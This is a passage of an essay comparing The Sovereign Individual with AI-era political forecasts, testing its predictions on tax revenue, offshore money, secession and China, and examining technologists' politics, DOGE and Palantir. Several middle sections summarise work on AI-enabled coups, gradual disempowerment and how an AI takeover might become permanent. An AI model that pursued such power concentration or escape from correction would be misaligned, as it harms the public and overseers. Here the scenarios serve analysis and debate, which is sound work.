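Most of these writers worry about states and companies that no longer need ordinary people. The economist Samuel Hammond began instead with the possibility that AI would break up the state. His essays, published by the Foundation for American Innovation as *AI and Leviathan* (2023), are the closest in the AI literature to the techno-libertarian forecast.

Hammond argues that companies can adopt AI faster than American agencies, which have to get through procurement rules, lawsuits and the Senate. The constitution also limits governments more than companies. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would stop a prosecutor from forcing a suspect to take the test, but an employer could analyse a secret recording of an employee's face. A federal law restricts lie-detector tests at work, but Hammond expects it to become unenforceable.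 In his account, the state falls behind as a result, and people turn to private firms for order and safety.

In the third essay, he set out a scenario with rough dates. In the early 2030s, tax revenue falls because income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make tax returns harder to audit. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance networks, and the federal government mainly manages contracts. After 2040, many cities turn themselves into company towns, and some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations.

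Much of this resembles Davidson and Rees-Mogg's argument, but Hammond presents it as a warning. He was an anarchist as a teenager and changed his mind after concluding that small opt-in jurisdictions, like Srinivasan's network states, would invite conquest. To protect themselves, they would merge, sign treaties and raise armies, eventually rebuilding the states they were meant to replace. "Weakening the nation-state is thus not synonymous with promoting liberty," he wrote. Switzerland and Afghanistan both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but Switzerland has institutions that hold its cantons together.

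Ride-hailing is Hammond's small-scale example of private government. He reports that taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in markets like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, which moved control from a public commission to companies with their own ratings and rules. But the government eventually caught up. New York's commission also licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars. Hammond himself cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and the telegraph made the federal bureaucracy grow by helping politicians monitor distant officials. AI could also make the bureaucracy grow by making officials easier to monitor.

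Hammond later co-wrote *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which warns equally of a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone and an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups with powerful AI. Residents of Hammond's company towns might find the two hard to tell apart, because the company would also watch them and decide whether they could vote.

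### The same premises, opposite conclusions

*The Sovereign Individual* and these newer works both treat political rights largely as a by-product of what rulers need. They also share a source, the historian Charles Tilly. Davidson and Rees-Mogg used his work to explain why large states won wars, and Kulveit and colleagues use it to explain why states that needed soldiers and taxpayers ended up giving them schools and votes. Both the book and the newer works expect a new technology to change how much rulers and citizens need each other.

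| Work | What technology changes | Who gains | Does anyone have to plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Sovereign Individual* | Able people can take their work and money anywhere | Talented, mobile individuals | No |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Companies adopt AI faster than governments | Companies, private cities and a few individuals | No |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | AI replaces the helpers a coup needs | A few officials, officers or executives | Yes |
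| *The Intelligence Curse* | AI replaces workers as a source of money | States and companies that control AI | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state | Possibly no human being | No |

The conclusions differ because the writers make different assumptions about what creates wealth. In *The Sovereign Individual*, it is the skill of talented people, who take it with them when they leave the country. Drago and Laine expect it to be AI systems, which run in data centres that cost billions of dollars and, like oil fields, can't be moved abroad.

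In the earlier model, the investor's threat to leave limited her taxes only because the government wanted her money. Suppose AI takes over her work, so that she pays no tax but still uses public services that cost $50,000 a year. Even if she could leave for free, her threat would be worthless, because the government would save $50,000 a year if she left. She could bargain better if she owned part of a data centre, at least while a court protected her shares. *The Sovereign Individual* could therefore be right about a small class of owners but not about the talented professionals it was written for.

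The two literatures also differ on force. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected computers to help small groups and defenders, which would lower the returns to large-scale violence. An army of machines that never desert would raise those returns for whoever could afford it. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's own example of the machine gun is consistent with this possibility, since its effect on empires reversed once it had spread. AI's effect on these returns depends partly on how long a few groups control the best systems.

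### Wide access, human labour and rivals

If strong AI remains widely available, ordinary people may keep some of their leverage by using it to start businesses, check what officials tell them and organise. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that a loyal personal AI would help, but only at the margin, because states and corporations would have AI too. How much this limits the benefit depends on the task. A tenant in court may need only one good AI lawyer, even if her landlord has a thousand. Having a thousand times as much computing power is a much bigger advantage in a war or a price war.

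Physical work gives people leverage for longer. Drago and Laine concede that rulers may need manual workers until robots improve. As long as people repair the power lines, a strike can shut down a data centre. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The survey dates from 2023 and so misses three years of rapid progress, but the gap between the two dates is a reminder that using a technology everywhere takes longer than inventing it. The 80,000 Hours profile also notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a government. That may be enough to start a coup, but Kapp had the troops to take Berlin and still failed because nobody would run the country for him.

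Rivals are another obstacle. Presidents, generals, billionaires and foreign governments would all lose if one group took over, and they have the means to resist. This makes rule by a single person or company less likely. It protects everyone else much less, because ten rival AI companies could keep one another in check without any of them needing the public. Kulveit and colleagues would add that rivalry pushes each company to automate.

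The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out the public's reaction. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and for including feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major conflict before the technology is complete. Barbrook and Cameron made a similar complaint about the technological determinism of the 1990s, and it applies to *The Sovereign Individual* too. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome it. The outcome may depend on timing. A general strike against automation would be powerful while most of the economy still runs on human labour but nearly useless afterwards, so the conflict Jedlička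 expects would need to come early.

Even a successful takeover might not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why every means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers some reasons: strikes and uprisings would have no force in a fully automated country, an AI government could preserve a dictator's policies after his death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. A small group would need far less than this to rule one country for ten years.

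## Whether states have lost power since 1997

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecasts in *The Sovereign Individual* are now old enough to check. The economist Glen Weyl checked them thoroughly in a 2022 review. He had once belonged to Silicon Valley's circle of Ayn Rand followers, where he remembered the book's politics being conventional wisdom. He judged the book "wildly inaccurate" and challenged its fans to name a surprising prediction that had come true. Most of his verdicts still hold, but his figures need updating and a few of his corrections are mistaken.

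### Tax revenue

The most important forecast is that governments' taxing capacity would fall by 50 to 70 percent. The longest comparable record covers the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), their average tax revenue reached 33.0 percent of GDP in 1999, then a record, so the 1997 figure can't have been higher. In 2024 it was 34.1 percent, a new record. A fall of half from 33.0 percent would have left the average at 16.5 percent, below the 18.3 percent in Mexico, which collects the least of any member.

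Poorer regions collect less tax, but their revenue isn't collapsing either. The OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026) puts the Asia-Pacific average at 19.7 percent of GDP, after rising four years in a row.

Some countries do collect less than they used to. Sweden's revenue fell from 50.0 percent of GDP in 2000 to 41.4 percent in 2024, and America's fell from 28.3 to 25.6 percent. Weyl wrote that the American share had hardly moved, which understates a drop of about a tenth. But 2000 was the peak of a stock market boom, and Congress has cut taxes several times since, so lawmakers chose at least part of the drop.

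Governments did compete for companies that could relocate, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. The average OECD corporate tax rate fell from about 32 percent in 2000 to about 24 percent in the early 2020s. But corporate tax revenue rose over the same period, from 3.1 to 3.8 percent of GDP, partly because governments removed exemptions as they cut rates. Taxes on goods and services fell from 10.8 to 10.4 percent of GDP, although Davidson and Rees-Mogg had thought consumption taxes would survive when income taxes failed.

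They expected redistribution to collapse along with tax revenue. Weyl checked this against figures on how much taxes and benefits reduce inequality in 24 rich countries and found no trend since 2005.

### Bank accounts and multinational profits

Davidson and Rees-Mogg quoted a prediction that offshore banks would soon open encrypted accounts for customers they could not identify, so that even a tax office with an informant inside the bank would learn nothing. Ten years later, Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told American investigators how the Swiss bank helped clients hide money. Unlike the banks in the prediction, UBS knew who its customers were. In 2009 it paid $780 million to avoid prosecution, and it later handed over about 4,450 customers' names.

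Congress followed in 2010 with a law that withholds 30 percent of many payments from the United States to any foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers. Other governments created the Common Reporting Standard, which Thiel complains about, and began exchanging data in 2017. In 2023 they exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that evasion through offshore accounts had fallen by about two thirds in less than ten years. The rich can still hide wealth in property, which the standard doesn't cover.

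A similar system for crypto-assets is just starting. Under rules the OECD drew up in 2022, exchanges and brokers in Britain, the European Union and dozens of other places began recording their customers' trades in January 2026, and tax offices are due to start sharing the data in 2027. Someone who keeps her own keys and trades directly with other people escapes these reports. Part of this gap is a political choice, because in 2025 the US Congress repealed a rule that would have made decentralised exchanges report their users.

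The global minimum tax is the most direct attack on jurisdictional competition. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that a multinational with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent on its profits wherever it operates. Suppose a company books €1 billion of profit in a territory with no corporate tax. Its home country can charge it €150 million, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where it operates can. The territory may also collect the money first, and has good reason to, since the company would otherwise pay the same amount to another country.

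Bermuda, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg had invoked when they called cyberspace "Bermuda in the sky with diamonds", drew that conclusion and introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals in 2025. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) reports that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey expect windfalls, and asks whether countries will now compete through regulation and tax incentives instead. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland, long a low-tax base for American companies, expects €5 billion from the minimum tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term.

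The agreement has survived, but with a large exception. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the tax. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories adopted a compromise. RSM, an accounting firm, says that companies from qualifying countries no longer owe top-ups to their home government or to third countries, and that only the United States qualified at that point. American companies still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits made within its borders. The campaigner Zorka Milin, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, said the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

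### Digital gold and digital dollars

Admirers often credit *The Sovereign Individual* with predicting bitcoin. Weyl objects that the digital gold in the book was a claim on real gold. The book describes a mining company, or a bank of "greater repute than any government", issuing encrypted receipts for gold, perhaps for single bars identified by molecular signatures and holograms. A bitcoin is not a claim on anything. The book's example of such a bank was the Swiss Bank Corporation, which merged into UBS in 1998, and the Swiss government had to rescue UBS in 2008.

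Weyl is less fair about another passage. He quotes Davidson and Rees-Mogg as predicting that at least one party to every transaction would probably use a currency that wasn't legal tender for them. But they were writing about "transactions spanning the globe", where this was already common, as when a Thai company pays a Brazilian one in dollars.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted the purpose of the new money more accurately than its form. They wanted money that no government could inflate, and bitcoin's supply is capped at 21 million coins, a limit no government can vote to raise. At their peak in October 2025, all bitcoins were worth about $2.5 trillion, but people mostly hold them as an investment. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, about 7 percent of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, but only about 1 percent had bought anything with it. According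 to the Bank for International Settlements, banks and investors traded $9.6 trillion of currencies a day in April 2025, and the dollar was on one side of 89 percent of those trades.

Governments have also kept the power to inflate their currencies. American consumer prices rose by about 18 percent between January 2021 and January 2024. Bitcoin was poor protection in 2022, when inflation peaked, because it lost more than 60 percent of its value. Governments can also sometimes get hold of bitcoin. In October 2025 American prosecutors disclosed that the government held about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, which they linked to a fraud ring in Cambodia.

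The private digital money that people do spend is mostly stablecoins. About $300 billion of them existed by late 2025, nearly all tied to the dollar. Their issuers hold much of the backing in short-term American government debt, so an Argentine who swaps pesos for stablecoins is moving savings out of Argentina's currency and indirectly lending to the US Treasury. American law also requires approved issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Tether, the largest issuer, is based in El Salvador but has frozen customers' tokens at the request of American investigators.

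Stablecoins make American sanctions easier to evade, as some Russian companies have done, because tokens can change hands many times before anyone freezes them. The issuers also keep the interest on their reserves. At 4 percent, $300 billion earns $12 billion a year, and some of that would have gone to the Federal Reserve if people had held banknotes instead. But these drawbacks are small compared with the advantage of having foreigners save in dollars. So far, stablecoins have mainly extended American monetary power and weakened that of countries with unstable currencies.

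### Canada, Belgium and Italy

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected heavily indebted countries to break up first, naming Canada, Belgium and Italy. They thought it "only a matter of time" before a referendum dissolved Canada. This was a reasonable worry when they wrote, because Quebec had rejected independence by about one percentage point in October 1995. Quebec has not voted on independence since, though the Parti Québécois has promised another referendum.

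They also expected people in Alberta to tire of paying for the rest of Canada. Alberta is a good test because it is rich in oil and its taxpayers send more to the federal government than they get back. In October 2026, Albertans voted on whether to stay in Canada or hold a binding referendum on leaving. About 75 percent chose to stay, according to the preliminary count reported in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026).

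Belgium and Italy are also intact. Bart De Wever, whose party wants an independent Flanders, became prime minister of Belgium in February 2025. The Northern League, which once campaigned for northern Italy to secede, dropped "Northern" from its campaign name and joined national governments.

Weyl argues that secession was more common in the period Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought best for large states. The law article *Revolt of the rich* counts 141 newly independent countries between 1945 and 2010, few of which appeared after 1997. Most were former colonies, however, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg attributed their independence to cheap weapons, which they thought had made empires too expensive to hold. It is harder for them to explain why the new states of the past three decades, such as East Timor, Kosovo and South Sudan, were poor and had just come through wars, and why no rich region has left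 a rich country.

Weyl also says that Davidson and Rees-Mogg got the debts wrong, and that Canada's has never exceeded its GDP. Whether he is right depends on the measure. FRED's *General government gross debt for Canada* (2025), which uses International Monetary Fund data for all levels of government, gives 100.2 percent of GDP for 1996, which would make Davidson and Rees-Mogg right, but just barely. On the narrower measure in FRED's *Central government debt, total (% of GDP) for Canada* (2026), the figure was 78 percent, so Weyl could be right. The broader measure is stronger evidence against the forecast than his correction is, because it shows that Canada's debt had risen to 110.8 percent of GDP by 2024, higher than when they called it a threat to the country's survival, and Alberta still voted to stay.

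Weyl made a similar slip about literacy. He denied that any federal survey had found 90 million American adults with poor skills, but the Education Department's 1993 report put about that many in the lowest two of its five levels. Davidson and Rees-Mogg exaggerated how little those adults could do, but they didn't make up the number.

### China and the large states

Thiel conceded in 2020 that Davidson and Rees-Mogg had missed the rise of China. They had considered it, but thought that the online economy might well turn out to matter more than China over the following three decades. By the World Bank's figures, China's GDP grew from about $1 trillion in 1997 to almost $19 trillion in 2024. The online economy also became enormous, but much of it grew up inside China under the Communist Party's control. When the billionaire Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators in October 2020, they stopped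 the stock market listing of his payments company within two weeks, and he largely vanished from public view for months.

A defender could note that Davidson and Rees-Mogg also allowed that fast-growing Asian countries "may endure for generations". This fits China well but conflicts with their forecast that China would be near collapse or transformed by 2025. They also expected the European Union to fail, but it has grown from 15 members in 1997 to 27 today, even though Britain has left.

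Thiel's preface to the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book lists trends that he thought still held, including the "arguable obsolescence of interstate warfare". Two years later, Russia invaded Ukraine with well over 100,000 troops. The war has partly supported their theory, because cheap drones have helped a smaller country hold off a larger one. But Ukraine has also needed conscription, high taxes and weapons from large states.

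### What Davidson and Rees-Mogg got right

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected people to do office work from anywhere, and gave the example of a Toronto firm hiring a bookkeeper in Budapest or Bangalore. India now exports more than $200 billion of software and business services a year. In the United States, the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that people worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019 and more than a quarter in 2023. Remote work spread later than Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, and only because of a pandemic. It has also done less to free people from governments than they hoped, since many home workers still go to the office part of the week and so must live near it.

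Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that incomes would become more equal between countries and more unequal within them. The economist Branko Milanovic estimates that inequality among all the world's people fell substantially between the late 1980s and 2018, mainly because Asian incomes caught up. The richest 1 percent of Americans have taken a larger share of income since 1997, although economists dispute how much larger. In much of western Europe, the change has been small. The cause often differed from the one Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave. They had expected talented people to find work online despite bad governments, but China caught up largely through factories, ports and an active government.

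Rhodes also credits them with foreseeing a nationalist revolt by people whose skills had lost value. This was an impressive prediction to make two decades before Brexit and Trump's first term. But they expected the revolt to come as the welfare state collapsed, whereas rich countries now spend, on average, a larger share of GDP on social programmes than they did in 1997.

| Forecast | Outcome | Source |
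|---|---|---|
| Taxing capacity falls by 50 to 70 percent | Average revenue rose from 33.0 percent of GDP in 1999 to 34.1 percent in 2024 | OECD |
| Governments can no longer redistribute much income | No trend in 24 rich countries since 2005 | Weyl |
| Private money, probably backed by gold, replaces national money in large transactions | The dollar was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in 2025 | Bank for International Settlements |
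| Canada, Belgium and Italy break up | All three are intact; about 75 percent of Alberta's voters chose Canada | BNN Bloomberg |
| The online economy matters more than China | Both grew enormously, and China's government controls its part of the internet | World Bank, for China's GDP |
| Office work can be done from anywhere | Largely true, but much of it is only part of the week | Barrero, Bloom and Davis |
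| Incomes become more equal between countries | True, mainly because of Asia | Milanovic |
| People left behind turn to nationalism | True, but the welfare state did not collapse | Rhodes |

### Do high earners leave when taxes rise?

Davidson and Rees-Mogg calculated that a top American earner who moved to a place without income tax could end up $55 million richer. They thought it obvious that people on the streets of New York or Toronto, if asked, would say they would move to Bermuda for that sum.

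Most people who could move to avoid tax have stayed. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young et al., 2016) covers every American who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. Some did move to avoid tax, mostly to Florida, but too few to matter much to state budgets. People who earn that much often have a business, clients and children at school where they live.

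Some groups are far more mobile. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of residents when the share of income they keep after tax changes by 1 percent. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) found an elasticity of about 1.8 for scientists with many patents moving between American states. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez (2013) found about 1 for foreign footballers in Europe but only about 0.15 for players in their home country. Denmark gave highly paid foreigners a special low tax rate in 1991, and a later study led by Kleven found the scheme doubled their number.

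The effect on revenue depends on how high taxes already are. If a government raises its rate from 60 to 61 percent, people keep 39 percent of their income instead of 40, a drop of 2.5 percent. With an elasticity of 1.8, the number of taxpayers falls by 4.5 percent and revenue falls by about 3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.15, hardly anyone leaves and revenue rises by about 1 percent. If the government raises its rate from 5 to 6 percent, revenue rises by more than 17 percent even at the higher elasticity. A government can therefore raise money from mobile people with a low tax, but it may lose revenue by increasing a tax that is already very high.

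People can also respond to higher taxes without moving. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu (2019) found that after California raised taxes on high incomes in 2012, an extra 0.8 percent of the people in the new top bracket left the state the next year. California lost nearly half of the revenue it might have expected from the increase, mostly because those who stayed reported less income.

The very richest often have even less need to leave. In 2021 the news organisation ProPublica obtained tax records for the 25 richest Americans and reported that over five years their wealth had grown by $401 billion and they had paid $13.6 billion in federal income tax. Most of the gain was in shares they hadn't sold, and US law doesn't tax such gains. Some rich people do leave countries that tax wealth. After Norway raised its wealth tax in 2022, several of its richest people moved to Switzerland, and Norway tightened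 its tax on people who emigrate.

### Which step in the argument failed

If Davidson and Rees-Mogg were merely too early, their forecasts should be slowly coming true. Those about digital money and remote work are, but tax revenue has risen, and offshore evasion has fallen since the 2010s. This suggests a flaw in the mechanism they proposed.

Wealth did become easier to move, and strong encryption is now free, but it was a mistake to assume that governments depend mainly on wealth that can move. In 2023, social security contributions, taxes on goods and services, and taxes on property supplied about 62 percent of the average OECD country's tax revenue. Much of the rest was income tax on wages. Employers and shops hand over most of this money, and they are easy to find.

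Revenue averaged 32.9 percent of GDP in both 2000 and 2007, long before tax offices began to exchange bank data under the common standard, so cooperation among states can't explain why revenue held up at first. Cooperation does help to explain why states later recovered some of the money that had escaped tax, such as income from hidden accounts and profits booked in Bermuda.

Some of this cooperation was coerced. UBS gave up its clients' names because American prosecutors could have shut it out of the world's most important financial market. Only a very large state could have made that threat, though Davidson and Rees-Mogg had expected size to stop being an advantage. Size also let the United States win an exemption from the minimum tax for its companies.

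The same power could undo the arrangement. The United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard, and if other large countries withdrew from it or from the minimum tax, countries would again compete for mobile money. But even losing all corporate tax would reduce revenue by far less than 50 to 70 percent. Personal income tax and social security contributions supply about half of the average OECD country's tax revenue, mostly from wages. AI that replaced most workers would threaten those taxes far more than encryption has.

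## What technologists' opinions, spending and conduct show

A founder may say in a survey that taxes on the rich should rise, fund a campaign against one of those taxes, and run a company that depends on public contracts. Her survey answer costs her nothing. Her donation costs her money, but she may have made it more to win goodwill than to express a belief. Her contracts show what her company depends on, which may not be what she wants. All three kinds of evidence bear on whether powerful technologists want a weaker state that leaves them alone, a state that serves them, or a stronger state that they help to build.

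### What founders told a survey

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports the best evidence on opinions, a survey of technology founders and company leaders. Broockman and Malhotra told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that before the survey nobody had hard data on whether Silicon Valley was libertarian, as some people said, or its leaders were loyal Democrats, as others thought. According to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, they ran the survey in February 2017 and drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. About 600 people answered, and the researchers compared them with voters and campaign donors from both parties.

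Most of the founders were not libertarians. The Cato Institute's *What would life be like if we overthrew politicians* notes that about three quarters of them had voted for Hillary Clinton. They were very liberal on social issues and favoured higher taxes on the rich and universal health care. About a quarter said they would like to live in a society where the government provides only defence and policing, which is close to Nozick's minimal state, compared with a majority of Republican donors.

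They sided with the Republicans on regulation. They thought the law made it too hard to fire workers, and they wanted unions to have less influence. They would let markets run freely and then redistribute the income.

The founders might oppose regulation only out of self-interest, so the researchers ran an experiment. They asked some people whether Uber should charge more when many people want a ride, and others whether florists should charge more on a holiday. Most ordinary voters disliked these price rises. The founders accepted them from both Uber and florists, which suggests that they like markets in general, not only the ones they profit from.

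These answers don't fit any of the three accounts well. Winters, who thinks the very rich care above all about defending their fortunes, would not expect most founders to favour higher taxes on people like themselves. But most people in the sample ran ordinary start-ups, and his argument is strongest for people with $10 billion at stake, which few of them could have had. The published results also contain little about defence or public contracts, the topics most relevant to the other two accounts.

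### Donations since 2024

The survey predates the industry's visible move towards Donald Trump, so later donations and endorsements help to check whether its findings still hold. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had often backed Democrats, endorsed Trump that July. They complained about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI start-ups, and about its proposal to tax the rich on gains from shares they had not yet sold.

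But Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave millions to support Kamala Harris, and employees of the largest technology companies still gave mostly to Democrats. The change was greatest among the richest technologists, but it was partial even among them. The founders who answered the 2017 survey, most of whom voted for Clinton, would also have recognized Andreessen's objection to regulation.

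After the election, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and so did Sam Altman personally. These gifts are poor evidence of anyone's opinions, since a company with business before the government has reason to please whoever wins.

### Two AI networks in the 2026 elections

The AI industry's election committees are more informative because they had a stated aim. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that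 its strategy was also to punish state lawmakers who promoted such laws.

A national rulebook is an odd goal for anyone who agrees with *The Sovereign Individual*. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wanted many governments to compete for business, and a single federal law would end that competition on AI. A libertarian could reply that there isn't much competition to lose. If New York regulates every AI model its residents use, a company that moves to Texas must still follow the rule or give up its New York customers. The reply makes sense if the federal rules are light. But the companies would still be asking Washington to use its power over the states on their behalf, which is more consistent with a government that serves them than with one that has become weaker.

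Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

Together, the Leading the Future and Public First networks put about two fifths of their primary spending into one Democratic race in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could be sure what its spending had achieved.

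After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. In all, they spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Stan writes that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The networks also spent on state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. These elections matter to both sides because most American AI laws have come from the states.

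Public First doesn't fit well with Cohen and Slobodian's expectation that technologists will resist inspectors. Its donors may believe in the safeguards, or they may expect strict rules to hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic. But if the rules worked, the government would gain power over Anthropic too. At the least, technologists who disagree this much over AI laws don't have a common plan for the state.

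### What the Department of Government Efficiency cut

DOGE gave Musk an unusual chance to shrink a government directly. He first talked of cutting $2 trillion from the federal budget. By late 2025 DOGE claimed savings of just over $200 billion, but reporters found that figure full of errors. Federal spending had meanwhile risen from about $6.75 trillion to about $7 trillion in a year. Federal employment did fall, as roughly 300,000 people left the civilian workforce in 2025, some of them under plans that DOGE didn't run.

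The distribution of the cuts is more informative than their total, because some parts of the government shrank while others grew. DOGE shut down most of the foreign aid agency, USAID. It also tried to dismiss most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which would have supervised a payments service Musk was planning, but judges intervened. The tax agency lost about a quarter of its employees within months, including nearly a third of the revenue agents who carry out audits. But the administration exempted soldiers and immigration officers from its main job cuts, and in July 2025 Congress added well over $100 billion each for defence and for border and immigration enforcement.

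On Fukuyama's chart, the federal government became weaker at taxing and probably stronger at coercing. The two changes were connected, since the tax agency agreed in April 2025 to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for. Records that people had supplied to pay tax could then be used to deport them. Hanson and Sigman found that taxing and coercing usually rise and fall together, but the Trump administration was trying to weaken the first while strengthening the second.

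This outcome doesn't suit a libertarian like Nozick, who cares most about limiting coercion, but it does benefit rich founders. Fewer auditors are left to question their tax returns, while employers still withhold tax from everyone else's wages. However, Trump chose most of these priorities, and a president with no ties to Musk might also have wanted more deportations and fewer tax audits.

Musk's behaviour is mixed evidence. In June 2025 he attacked Trump's main budget bill as a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the deficit, which helped to end their alliance. He seemed sincere in wanting smaller government, though the bill also removed subsidies for buyers of electric cars, which Tesla sells. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Slobodian and Tarnoff would expect that result,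 and it came when the president had strong political reasons to look for another supplier.

### Palantir as a supplier

Governments provided about 55 percent of Palantir's revenue in 2024, so the company benefits from a state that can afford its software. Whether Palantir makes that state stronger or more dependent varies with the contract.

In England, Palantir leads the group of companies that run the Federated Data Platform for the National Health Service (NHS). The platform lets hospitals connect records from separate systems, for example to match patients waiting for surgery with free operating theatres. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, a tiny fraction of the NHS budget, but a hospital that plans its operations with the software would find it hard to do without.

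The contract has several protections against this. NHS England's *Contract explainer* shows that the NHS committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to extend the deal in stages until 2031. In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) explains that each hospital trust controls the data in its own version of the platform. Digital Health News' *FDP 'here to stay' says Patel as Palantir contract faces review* reports an official assurance that the supplier doesn't control the data. Critics still feared that the NHS would be unable to switch suppliers, and two parliamentary committees recommended ending the contract at the first opportunity, in March 2027.

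In November 2026 ministers chose to keep Palantir's NHS contract until 2029 and then replace it. The health minister, James Frith, called the two-year extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). He said the new contract would emphasise open standards, but didn't say whether Palantir could bid for it. Bidding is due to start in the second half of 2027 and take eighteen months, so it will end between January and June 2029. The extension runs out in March 2029, and a new supplier would need time to take over, so a small delay would give ministers a reason to keep Palantir for another year.

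So the NHS can leave Palantir, but slowly and at some cost. Any large software supplier might put a customer in that position without intending to control the government. The next round of bidding should provide better evidence. If Palantir is allowed to compete and supports open standards that would make it easier to replace, that would count against the idea that it wants a captive customer.

Palantir's record in the United States shows why its position might change. In 2016, when it was trying to enter a market dominated by older contractors, it sued the US Army for refusing to consider commercial software, and won. The ruling made the army's buying more competitive. In 2025 the army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's products into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The army expects lower prices, but it will also have less reason to consider other suppliers.

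Palantir has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for more than a decade. In April 2025 ICE gave it about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. The next month, thirteen former employees signed a letter accusing the company of abandoning its principles. Palantir usually responds that elected governments set policy and that its software records what officials do with the data.

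Palantir's contract for ImmigrationOS is strong evidence against the view that the company wants a weaker state, because a company that wanted the state to be unable to find people would not sell it such software. The contract doesn't show whether Karp wants a stronger state for its own sake or a reliable customer, because he would sign it in either case.

### California's tax on billionaires

In 2026 a health workers' union asked Californians to approve Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires. The union expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. The tax would have covered anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to leave before knowing whether it would pass. On the last day of 2025 Thiel's investment firm announced a new office in Miami, though he had registered to vote in Florida in March 2024.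 Bloomberg's *Thiel Opens Miami Office as California Weighs Billionaires Tax* (2025) also reports that some wealthy Californians were trying to reduce their ties to the state before the 1 January cutoff.

The billionaires who opposed the tax relied much more on persuasion. Hwang (2026) reports in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one and that voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Voters also approved the billionaires' counter-measure, Proposition 42, which will make future wealth taxes harder to enact, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).

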